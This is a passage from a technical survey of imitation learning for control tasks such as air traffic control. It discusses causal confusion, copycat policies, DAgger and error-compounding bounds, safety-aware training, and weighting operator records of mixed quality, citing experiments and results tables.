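Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The model that made this error settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs. In all three of its runs, the corrected model was playing the best machine almost every time by the end.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran the same kind of problem for 2,000 rounds, varying how reliable the expert and the feedback were. Small changes in either could switch the cloned policy from matching the expert to repeatedly choosing one machine picked at random. A policy that did not treat its own choices as the expert's matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

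They also prove that learning from the model's own situations can match the expert's average performance in the long run, provided that:

- the history eventually reveals the hidden context
- the expert could still recover from the model's early mistakes
- the model is flexible enough to use what the history reveals.

The military example fails at least one of these conditions. Once a flight has entered an active area, the mistake can't be undone, and the activity may never show up in the tracks. The guarantee also concerns an average over a long run, in which a few early errors hardly count, but air traffic controllers can't disregard those errors.

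Old recordings alone generally cannot teach the model the correct response to its own actions. If the model sends the first flight straight on during an active day, the recording for that day doesn't show what should happen next, because the controller turned the flight. Recordings that begin with a flight going straight on come from quiet days. Ortega and colleagues point out that even unlimited recordings would not solve this problem, so the designer has to add assumptions about the hidden context. The problem is small when the observations reveal the context, for example if the display shows the area as active.

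### Repeating the previous action

Copying can fail even without a hidden message like the telephone call. A driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds. If the record has one action per second, a model that always repeats the previous action is right in 58 of 59 predictions. It misses only the moment when the driver sets off, so in use it would never start moving. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, and expect it when actions are strongly correlated over time and the model can recover the previous action from its inputs. Both conditions usually hold in air traffic control, where most flights carry on unchanged from one minute to the next.

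When the records omit what the operator knew, a policy can closely match the recorded decisions and still fail in use. Lee (2026), in *AERO-VPA*, trained a drone policy on about 5.5 million frames from a planning program that had information the drone lacked. The policy's median error in commanded speed was only 0.02 metres per second on held-out frames, but it failed all 60 missions in simulated forests.

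Lee found the cause by swapping one input at a time with the same input from another frame. Swapping the last command changed the output by 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01, so the policy was barely using the image or the goal. This test needs only the recorded data, so a designer could run it on a model of controllers' actions before using the model with real traffic.

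### Remedies that work with old records

Removing the input that a model copies can lead it to copy a similar one. In the drone study, the policy without the last command as an input followed the drone's measured velocity instead, which is nearly the same as that command. A later version without either input responded to the image and the goal, but it predicted the planner's actions much less accurately and succeeded in only 13.3% of missions.

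Wen and colleagues kept the history and tried to remove only the unhelpful part. They trained a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, given the current action, and adjusted those features during training to make the prediction fail. They tested this on simulated robots whose speeds they had hidden. The table gives average rewards on four of the six tasks.

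| Robot | Current observation only | With history | History with copying suppressed | 1,000 answers from the expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 (500,000 answers) | 4,963 |

History alone helped on five of the six tasks, while suppressing the copying helped on all six. On the Hopper task, a version using only the second network had about ten times the prediction error of plain cloning with history, but more than twice the reward. A designer who chose between the two by prediction error would have picked the worse policy.

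Swamy and colleagues doubt that such results will carry over to real problems, because in their theory only interaction with the environment can reliably prevent the copying. Recent work with physical robots partly supports both sides. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that modern diffusion-based policies tend to underuse past actions instead of copying them. Its remedy is to train the policy to predict past actions as well as future ones.

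In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested that remedy on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key. The average success rate was 14.4% with only the current observation, 12.8% with a plain history and 31.8% when the policy also predicted past actions. It reached 53.6% when the policy received only the current observation and a few key moments, such as the opening of a drawer, chosen by an AI model that interprets images.

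Mark and colleagues think the underlying problem is that demonstrations cover too few of the possible histories. In a simulated task of entering a password, they trained the policy's image network to report how many buttons it had pressed, which the policy needed to know. This improved accuracy on unseen demonstrations, but in the policy's own attempts, accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. On one of the physical tasks, with enough extra demonstrations, a policy given the plain history performed as well as one given the key moments.

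For a control room, the equivalent would be to replace the full history with a short list of events, such as the last instruction to each flight and the last handover. None of these studies tested this on controllers' records. The events would need to be chosen carefully, because the earlier flights' detours, which misled the model in the military example, would also look like key moments.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates what only the expert sees from disturbances that neither the expert nor the model sees. Its method uses earlier parts of a recording as an instrument, a variable that influences the recorded state but has no separate link to the current disturbance. The method beat earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks. But like the other methods that use only old records,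 it can't recover a telephone call that left no trace in the data.

### Remedies that need new information

Interventions add information by changing something and observing the result. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs, then looked for the subset that worked. They did this either by running the candidate policies and comparing their total rewards, or by asking the expert about the situations where the candidates' actions differed most. Running the policies found the right inputs for two control tasks within tens of attempts. It also worked on the video games, where asking the expert did not. Nobody could run such trials in live airspace, so they would require a simulator that reproduces the hidden context as well as the traffic.

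Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary only the system's starting state and use the results to mask misleading inputs. Their method doesn't require asking the expert anything, but existing records can't supply the new starting states it needs. They tested it on two simple control systems.

DAgger is a widely used training method in which the expert says what to do in situations the model has reached. In the table above, 1,000 such answers raised the Walker's score from 592 to 2,170. The drone gained less. One round of DAgger raised its success rate from zero to 21.1%, and none of the five later versions did better. On recorded frames, the policies that still received the previous command as input kept copying it.

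Operators can also take over when the model goes wrong, which gives new examples exactly where it needs them. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, leave the original robot model unchanged and train a small module to add a correction:

correction = operator's action − original model's action

If the module receives the original model's action as an input, it can cancel that action and has to learn the operator's whole action from a few examples. Guo and colleagues prove that this setup is equivalent to ordinary cloning when the module can represent any function, so they withheld that input. After two hours of human data, the success rate for inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%. That gain reflects both the new corrections and the withheld input. Guo and colleagues still consider causal confusion a persistent risk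 in imitation learning.

Asking operators questions works only if they have the missing context when they answer. A controller who sees a replay of the military example without the telephone call has the same information as the model. But the controller may well ask whether the area was active, and the centre can then add that input to its records from then on. For the 200 days already recorded, it would need another archive, such as the military's schedule for the area.

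## How errors accumulate when the model is in control

A model can have all the information the operators had, agree with them in 99% of recorded situations, and still control badly. Suppose controllers would turn AEU666 by 20 degrees and the model turns it by 12. The two flights will then pass closer together than in almost any recorded case, because controllers kept such pairs well apart. The model has few examples of what to do next, so it is more likely to err again, perhaps by giving no instruction, which is the most common entry in the log. Each error makes the traffic less like the recorded situations, so further errors become more likely.

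The model causes this distribution shift itself, but outside disturbances can also put a model in unfamiliar situations, even one that copies the operators perfectly (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, 2025).

### A 1% error rate over 100 decisions

Take a task of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and an operator who always acts the same way in the same situation. Let ε be the share of the operator's situations in which the model would act differently. Now imagine the operator and the model each controlling the same traffic, with the same winds and pilots. Until their first disagreement, they have taken the same actions and face the same situations. The chance of at least one disagreement in T decisions is at most Tε. From then on, the model can do worse than the operator by at most 1 per decision, or T in total. Multiplying the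 two gives

J(π) ≤ J(π_op) + T²ε

where π_op is the operator's policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take this bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. It limits how far the model can fall short of the operator, whatever the operator's own gap from the optimum.

With ε = 1% and T = 100, the extra term is 100, the highest possible cost, so the bound does not rule out any outcome. The actual increase in cost depends on what happens after an error.

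| What happens after an error | Expected wrong decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The error affects only its own decision | 1 |
| Every later decision is wrong too, and the first error is equally likely at each step | 37 |
| Every later decision is wrong too, and the model always errs on the first decision | 100 |

The figure of 37 is the sum, over all the decisions, of the chance 1 − 0.99^t that an error has happened by decision t. In the last row, the model agrees with the operator on the other 99 recorded decisions, so its agreement rate is still 99%.

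The quadratic growth is easier to see at a lower error rate. At ε = 0.1%, the middle case gives about 4.9 wrong decisions in a task of 100 decisions and 18.8 in a task of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong decisions. If errors did not affect later decisions, the number would only double, from 0.1 to 0.2.

### Errors that the operator could repair

It is extreme to assume that one error spoils everything afterwards. A controller who took over after the 12-degree turn could simply turn AEU666 further. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the operator takes over immediately afterwards. Let ε′ be the model's error rate in the situations that the model itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that

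J(π) ≤ J(π_op) + uTε′

Their proof compares handing control to the operator after t decisions with handing it over one decision later. The later handover adds at most u to the total cost, and only if the model errs on that decision. Summing the T comparisons shows that the total increase is at most uTε′. For example, if repairing an error never adds more than 3, an error rate of 1% over 100 decisions adds at most 3 in total.

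If an error can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. Another problem is that recorded data can be used to estimate ε but not ε′. A model with an error rate of 1% in the operators' situations might have a rate of 30% in its own, and nobody could tell from the records alone.

### DAgger and its guarantee

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to lower ε′ directly. It works in rounds:

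1. Train a first policy on the operator's demonstrations.
2. Let the current policy control the system, sometimes sharing control with the expert, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

At the end, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has a cost of at most J(π_op) + uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the lowest average loss that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on all the collected situations. This version of the result assumes unlimited data in each round.

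The guarantee is therefore weak when ε_N is large. If the telephone call about the military area is missing from the model's input, no policy can predict the controller's answers well, and more rounds won't help. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that corrections help only when they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

### A pilot who cannot feel the controls

In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012), a human pilot used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly through a forest with one camera. The pilot avoided trees early, so most of the first recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The policy trained on these recordings drifted closer to trees than the pilot ever had, where it needed hard turns that the recordings did not contain.

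DAgger supplied those turns. In an indoor test with artificial trees, the pilot no longer had to step in after three rounds. Outdoors, the drone passed more than 680 trees over 3.4 kilometres of flight. It averaged about 50 metres between failures in sparse woodland and 40 metres in dense forest, where the pilot averaged about 80. In the sparse area, 29% of the failures happened because the camera's view was too narrow to show the tree the drone hit, a problem that more labels from the pilot would probably not have fixed.

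The pilot found it hard to give good labels while the drone flew itself. The drone did not respond to the joystick, so the pilot couldn't see the effect of a command and tended to turn too much. The pilot also had to react to unexpected movements, so the labels came late. Ross and colleagues added a line on the screen showing where the current command would take the drone, and let the pilot label recordings at a third of normal speed. The pilot could take over before a crash, so some of the most dangerous situations were missing from the data.

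*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) removed the need for the driver to label actions while the model controls the car. The driver watches the model drive, takes over when the car enters an unsafe situation, and keeps full control until it is safe again. Only these recoveries are added to the training data. The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, in a simulator and in a real car with simulated obstacles. All the methods started from a policy trained on 10,000 labels and then had five rounds of up to 2,000 more. In the simulator, HG-DAgger had fewer collisions and left the road less often than DAgger or plain cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the model had control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver's labels were getting worse, though they did not measure label quality separately.

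This approach needs someone to watch constantly and react quickly. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) points out that the task may exhaust the expert, since nobody knows in advance how many corrections the model will need. Alternatively, the model can trigger a call for help, though it may not do so when it is confidently wrong. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), a system of this kind soon performed almost as well as one with continuous human oversight.

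Air traffic conflicts develop over minutes, so slow reactions should matter less than they did for the drone. But controllers usually know the traffic because they have been working it, and a controller who sees a frozen situation created by a model may need time to understand it before giving a useful answer.

### When log loss avoids the growth

For years, the quadratic bound was a standard argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning with log loss can do much better. For an operator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability 1 − δ

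J(π) − J(π_op) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of complete demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and R is the range of the total cost. With a million possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the gap is at most 14% of R, whether a demonstration contains ten decisions or 10,000.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which still applies to a model with a 1% error rate. The older analysis guaranteed an error rate per decision of about 1/n, however long the demonstrations were, and then multiplied it by T to cover a whole run. Log loss adds up over all the decisions in a demonstration, so minimising it fits the probability of the whole sequence. Foster and colleagues show that the chance of any disagreement during a run then falls as 1/n, without the factor of T. In effect, longer demonstrations provide more evidence, so the model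 makes fewer errors per decision.

The result has conditions:

- The model must be able to represent the operator's policy exactly.
- It must use the same learned rule throughout the task, not a separate one for each step.
- The total cost must stay within a fixed range. If every decision can add a cost of 1, then R = T and the gap grows linearly.

In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the clone and the expert did not grow significantly with the length of the task. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, the gap grew, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex policy. The experts in these tests were neural networks, and the clones had the same design, so the first condition held by construction.

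Learning is slower when an operator's inconsistency affects the outcome, as when a tired controller sometimes picks a worse solution. The main term in the bound becomes proportional to √(σ²/n), where σ² measures how much the operator's varying choices differ in their expected results. Reducing the gap to a tenth then takes 100 times as many demonstrations, rather than 10 times as many. If a controller sometimes turns AEU666 and sometimes holds BAW123 down, and both work equally well, this variation adds nothing to σ².

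Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of asking the operator can beat plain cloning in every case. But they construct cases where asking helps a great deal, for example when the operator's first choice is hard to predict but any mistake is easy to correct at the next step.

### Where the conditions fail

A control-room model can rarely represent the operator's policy exactly, because it lacks some of the operator's information. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study learning when no available model matches the expert. They prove that when training predicts one step at a time, as behavioural cloning does, errors can grow with the length of the task even under log loss. A more robust version of the loss limits the growth to roughly linear, and no one-step prediction objective can do better.

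The bound of Foster and colleagues also compares the model with the operators as they actually acted, errors included. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how hard it is to match how the operator would act without the errors. Suppose each recorded decision has a probability η of coming from a source of noise. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−T. The inverse, (1 − η)^T, is the probability that a demonstration of T decisions contains no noise. With η = 5% and T = 100, that probability is about one in 170.

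This complicates the earlier finding that choosing the most common action removes independent errors. A vote works when there are many records of each situation. In a long task where errors have lasting effects, few recordings may reach the later situations that an error-free operator would have reached. If the learner can ask the noisy expert about situations the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds needed grows only as a power of T. Sriraman and colleagues confirmed the advantage of asking on arithmetic and mathematics problems, with AI models as the experts. Their theory assumes either that the noise is known, or that it is moderate and not too concentrated on any one wrong action. Habits that operators share would violate the second assumption.

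### Steering, dosing and other continuous actions

The theory for log loss does not carry over to continuous actions, because a model will almost never match a steering angle exactly, whereas it can do so for an instruction such as "climb to flight level 350".

Suppose a vehicle's sideways deviation from its path shrinks by 10% at each step if nobody intervenes. The operators' records contain only tiny deviations, so they hardly determine how a policy should respond to larger ones. If the clone's response wrongly adds 20% of the deviation at each step, the deviation grows by 10% per step. After 100 steps, a deviation of one metre would grow to nearly 14 kilometres if nothing else stopped it.

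Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such exponential growth can be unavoidable even when the system is stable and the expert is smooth and consistent. In my simple example, doing nothing would be safe. Their proof uses pairs of systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the records, where the control that stabilises one destabilises the other. The result applies to any method that learns only from expert data and produces a smooth policy without complicated randomness. If the system is unstable, no such method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

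Cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. More complex policies can also help, such as diffusion policies or ones that commit to several actions at once. In a simulation of one of the difficult systems, cloning with squared error accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved further when it carried out four or eight actions at a time, but sending no commands at all eventually beat every learned policy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two of these remedies, committing to several actions and collecting more varied data.

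These results matter most for driving, drones and continuous drug dosing. They matter less for air traffic control, because controllers usually give instructions some time apart and the autopilot keeps each aircraft stable in between.

### Why good operators leave poor examples of recovery

The better the operators are, the fewer near-accidents their records contain. A controller who always acts early never shows how to separate two flights that are already 6 miles apart and converging. Researchers can make the shortage worse, as when the makers of the Swedish dataset removed every flight that appeared in an incident report.Designers can create near-accidents on purpose by disturbing the system while the expert works. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, do this with a method called MPC-SafeGIL. At each step, a computer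 simulates many possible movements to find the push that would bring the robot closest to an accident. The system carries out the expert's action plus this push:

executed action = expert's action + disturbance

The training label is only the expert's action, so the model learns from the expert's attempt to get out of the dangerous situation and doesn't learn the push.

In a simulated test with a small quadrotor, 73% of runs were safe after this training and 41% after plain cloning. With the real quadrotor, the figures were 9 of 12 and 3 of 12, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The plain clone, whose training data contained very little backward flight, correctly backed away from an obstacle but kept flying backwards after a clear opening appeared. Random disturbances helped less than targeted ones, and in a test with a walking robot they did not help at all. Disturbances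 that are too strong can push the system into situations that nobody could recover from.

The experts in these experiments were computer programs, most of which had information that the learned policy lacked. The method assumes that the expert still acts well after a push. DAgger relies on a similar assumption, and in a simulated car race it did worse than plain cloning because the scripted driver's outputs were erratic when the car was away from its usual line.

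Qiu and colleagues did not test human operators. Complaints about lag in the driving and drone studies suggest that people may steer differently when a vehicle doesn't respond as they expect. A natural equivalent for controllers would be a simulator exercise in which a pilot climbs too slowly or turns the wrong way. Controllers have to handle such events anyway, so their responses should be more realistic than those of a driver resisting an artificial push on the wheel.

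### A few decisions that matter most

The agreement rate counts every decision equally, so a model that errs only on the few critical ones can score higher than a safer model that makes more errors, all of them harmless.

Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, propose a way to find the critical moments. They define the criticality of a situation s as the most that a small disturbance, d, can increase the risk of failure:

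criticality(s) = max F(s, a + d) − F(s, a)

Here a is the expert's action, and F is a learned score that rises with the risk of failure. To learn F, they freeze a cloned policy and train a second network to make it fail by adding small disturbances to its actions. When a robot hammers a nail, for example, criticality peaks just before the robot grasps the hammer, because a small misalignment at that point ruins the grasp.

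They then trained new policies that gave more weight to critical moments. The table shows success rates over 100 attempts at each of four simulated tasks.

| How training weighted the examples | Stack cubes | Turn a tap | Insert a peg | Hammer a nail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 68% | 39% | 26% | 61% | 48.5% |
| More weight when close to the object | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
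| More weight when critical | 91% | 47% | 25% | 83% | 61.5% |

The peg task did not improve, probably because the original policy was already fairly accurate at the critical moments. The poor results for closeness suggest that the distance between aircraft may also be a poor substitute for criticality in air traffic control, because the decisive moment may come when a controller clears a climb and the flights are still far apart.

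Ciftci and colleagues also used demonstrations from people who controlled a real robot arm remotely. Success rose from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. With 25 attempts each, the first difference could easily be chance. The method does not require the demonstrators to answer questions or recover from disturbances, but it treats their actions as correct. It also needs a place where the model can fail safely, which for a control room means a simulator, because the disturbing network is trained by causing failures. Because the method only reweights existing examples, it can't teach the model a recovery that nobody demonstrated.

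### Adding the safety rule to the training

The cloning loss ignores safety rules, so Cao and Borrelli (2026) add one to the training in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*. After each ordinary imitation step, their method takes several safety steps. In each one, a program called a safety filter finds the safe action closest to the one the model proposed, and training moves the model towards it. An action counts as safe if the car could take it, then brake while steering to the centre as a backup manoeuvre, and stay on the track throughout.

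They tested this in a simulated car race. The expert, a control program, cut corners so aggressively that it broke the track limits in about a quarter of episodes. All the learned policies used DAgger to collect data and drove without the filter in the final test.

| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Expert with the safety filter switched on | 0% | 5.219 s |
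| Imitation alone | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Imitation with a penalty for unsafe actions, at its best setting | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Imitation with separate safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The fourth row is the most relevant to operator records. Every label in that training set was safe, but the policy still left the track in 24 of 360 episodes. Removing unsafe actions from the records is therefore not enough to make a clone safe, because its own errors can lead it into dangerous situations.

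Much of the improvement seems to have come from the situations that the safer policy visited during training. When Cao and Borrelli trained an ordinary clone from scratch on data from a run with safety steps, it broke the limits in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 for an ordinary clone trained on data from a run without them. Their mathematical guarantee does not explain the result, because the race did not meet the guarantee's conditions and the guarantee covers only the situations in the training data. They recommend keeping a filter as a fallback when the policy is in use.

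Unlike the other methods, this one does not need a safe expert. It could in principle learn from drivers who roll through stop signs and still make the car stop. But it needs the expert to label new situations, and so far that expert has been a program in a simulator rather than a person. It also needs a reliable way to compute the nearest safe action. For two aircraft, that would mean predicting whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep them 5 miles or 1,000 feet apart, given the wind and each pilot's response time.

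## Learning from records of mixed quality with few quality labels

Most control-room records contain both good and poor decisions, and nobody has marked which are which. A model can't sort them from the operators' behavior alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann proved this for programs meant to infer people's goals from their actions.

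They describe a person by a reward, R, and a planner, p. The reward is the reverse of a cost and gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward into a policy, so it covers all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the record if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person follows. If a controller always holds BAW123 below AEU666, all of these descriptions fit:

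| What the controller wants | How the controller pursues it |
|---|---|
| To keep workload low | Competently |
| To save BAW123's fuel | Badly, through a habit of leaving climbing flights too low |
| To make workload as high as possible | By always choosing the worst action for that goal |
| To take exactly the actions in the record | Perfectly |

The descriptions predict the same action in every situation, so more records can't show which is correct. Any reward is consistent with any policy, because some planner ignores the reward and outputs that policy.

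Preferring the simplest description doesn't help either. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the third row, barely lengthens the description. The last row is close to the simplest description possible, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of human biases would be much longer. The last row is also the extreme case of the optimality assumption, since behavioural cloning rewards only the recorded action.

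People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they can do this only because they share assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour. Correcting operators' records also requires assumptions or information from outside those records.

| What the designer adds | What the designer does with it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Grades for a sample of decisions | Weights every decision by its estimated grade | The graders do not share the operators' errors |
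| A small set of trusted records | Gives weight to records that resemble them | The set is good and covers enough situations |
| Comparisons between recordings | Learns a score that explains the comparisons | The judges prefer the better recording |
| The operators' identities | Estimates each operator's skill | Errors are random, or operators differ only in how often they act well |
| A simulator and a cost | Scores the actions that the operator did not take | The simulator and the cost are right |

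### Grading a small sample

Confidence-weighted imitation works in four steps:

1. Experts grade a random sample of recorded decisions. Each grade, r, is the probability that the decision was a good one.
2. A classifier learns to predict the grade from the situation and the action.
3. The classifier estimates r for all the ungraded decisions.
4. The designer trains the policy with a weighted loss.

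For behavioural cloning, the weighted loss is

L_w(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ / α) log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

where α is the average grade, so the average weight is 1. The weights come from Bayes' rule. If p(x) is how often a pair x of situation and action occurs in the records, then

p(x | good) = r(x) p(x) / α

The weighted records therefore have the same proportions as a set of only the good decisions. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues derived these weights in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) for a different kind of imitation, which trains the policy in a simulator until a second network can't distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. The weights also apply to cloning.

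Ungraded decisions can also help to train the classifier. Let ℓ₊ be the classifier's loss on a decision if the decision was good, and ℓ₋ its loss if the decision was poor. The average loss is

E[r ℓ₊ + (1 − r) ℓ₋] = E[r (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)] + E[ℓ₋]

The last term doesn't contain r, so a designer can estimate it from ungraded decisions too.

Suppose that in 100 records of one situation, the controller followed a bad habit in 60 and took a better action in 40. If the graders give the habit 0.2 and the better action 0.8, the habit's total weight is 60 × 0.2 = 12 and the better action's is 40 × 0.8 = 32. The habit's share falls from 60% to 12/44, or about 27%.

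| Graders | Grade for the habit | Grade for the better action | Habit's share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27% |
| Give half the accurate grade to everything | 0.1 | 0.4 | 27% |
| Add 0.2 to every grade | 0.4 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Share the operators' habit | 0.7 | 0.5 | 68% |

Halving every grade does no harm, because α halves too. Random errors mostly average out when there are enough grades, but the classifier extends a shared bias to every ungraded record. If the graders share the habit, the model is worse than it would be without any grades. In this example, the better action becomes the most common one only if its grade is more than 1.5 times the habit's.

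Wu and colleagues tested their methods on simulated robots. Three computer policies, one of them optimal, provided the demonstrations, and 20% of the recorded actions had grades. The methods clearly outperformed the same kind of training without grades, and more ungraded data improved them further. When Wu and colleagues added random noise to the grades in one task, performance barely dropped, and they concluded that the methods were robust enough for human graders.

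That conclusion goes too far, because the grades came from a classifier, not people, and the test did not include bias. In a control room, the graders would probably be instructors or senior controllers, some of whom may have taught the habit. Wu and colleagues point out that people can grade a task they cannot perform, as basketball spectators do. A centre might therefore be able to bring in graders from elsewhere, if they understand the local airspace well enough.

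What graders are asked also matters. Wu and colleagues define r as the probability that a pair of situation and action came from the optimal policy. An optimal controller would almost never let two converging flights get within 6 miles of each other, so even a perfect recovery from that situation gets a grade near zero, and training nearly ignores it. Since recoveries are already scarce, it seems better to ask whether the action was good given the situation.

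### A trusted set and a larger mixed set

Instructors may find it easier to vouch for a few recordings than to grade individual decisions. A designer can then train a classifier to distinguish the trusted records from the mixed ones. If the two sets have equal weight in training and the classifier gives a decision a probability c of being from the trusted set, then

c / (1 − c) = frequency in the trusted set / frequency in the mixed set

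For example, if a decision makes up 2% of the trusted records and 1% of the mixed ones, each mixed record of that decision counts double. A decision that never occurs in the trusted records gets no weight.

The mixed set contains good decisions too, and this classifier learns to treat them as "mixed". Discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC), a method from 2022, allows for this. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) gives the loss for its classifier, D, as

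L(D) = η E_T[−log D] + E_M[−log(1 − D)] − η E_T[−log(1 − D)]

Here E_T is the average over the trusted set, E_M is the average over the mixed set, and η is a setting for the share of good decisions in the mixed set. The last term removes the penalty that those good decisions would otherwise add. D also receives the policy's probability for the action as an input, and the policy and D are trained together.

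DemoDICE, also from 2022, considers whole sequences of events. It calculates how often each pair of situation and action should occur under a policy that stays close to the trusted records without moving too far from the mixed ones. These frequencies must be consistent, because a policy can reach a situation only as often as its earlier actions lead there. An action therefore gains weight if it leads to situations that the trusted operators also reached.

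Researchers soon found weaknesses in these methods. In the experiments of *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023), DWBC and DemoDICE each did well on only one of two kinds of mixed data. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) warns that quality estimates tend to drift towards poor demonstrations when these are the majority. According to *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024), weighting data by its resemblance to an expert's wastes good actions in situations the expert never met.

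### What tests in 2025 and 2026 found

*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with policies trained only on the trusted set. The table gives success rates on eight simulated tasks.

| Task | Plain cloning, trusted set only | DWBC | DemoDICE | Diffusion policy, trusted set only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a way through a maze | 79.6% | 85.2% | 78.0% | 94.4% |
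| Park a car | 96.4% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| Sweep a block | 76.0% | 66.0% | 68.4% | 94.0% |
| Put a lid on a box | 54.8% | 64.8% | 82.0% | 64.8% |
| Push two blocks | 34.4% | 26.0% | 3.6% | 83.6% |
| Insert a peg | 66.4% | 60.8% | 67.2% | 53.6% |
| Hammer a nail | 96.0% | 88.0% | 96.8% | 79.2% |
| Move a ball | 70.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| Average | 71.8% | 67.1% | 69.8% | 79.1% |

On average, both weighting methods did slightly worse than ignoring the mixed data. The largest difference in the table is on pushing two blocks, a task where several strategies work. The diffusion policy, which can represent more than one strategy, did far better on this task than any weighting of the records. Yang and colleagues ran these tests to promote a method of their own, so they may have tuned the older methods less carefully. Results also varied a good deal between training runs.

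They then replaced the clean trusted set with impure ones. On the sweeping task, plain cloning succeeded 53.3% of the time when 22.7% of the trusted examples came from the expert, and 94.7% of the time when 84.3% did. DemoDICE succeeded more often than plain cloning with the less pure set (66.7%) but less often with the purer one (80.7%). On the box task, DWBC did worse than plain cloning with both the least pure and the most pure sets. Raising the purity of the trusted set made much more difference than the choice between these methods.

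*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) reports that the classifier tends to become biased when the trusted set is much smaller than the mixed one. A classifier that labels everything "mixed" is then almost always right, which is also why CODA's accuracy figures were misleading.

Yang and colleagues' own method adds more information by using hand-written rules to describe each recorded action in words, including how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good and how to correct it. The policy then learns to choose actions that would earn the same description as the expert's. It averaged a 79.2% success rate and beat plain cloning on all eight tasks. The extra knowledge comes from whoever writes the rules for each task. Yang and colleagues also had o4-mini, a small OpenAI model since replaced by much stronger ones, write the descriptions for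 the box task. Its ratings of action quality matched those from the rules only 46.1% of the time, and the success rate fell from 80.4% to 55.2%, about the same as with randomly shuffled descriptions. Newer models may grade actions better, but a designer would need to check their grades against experts' before using them.

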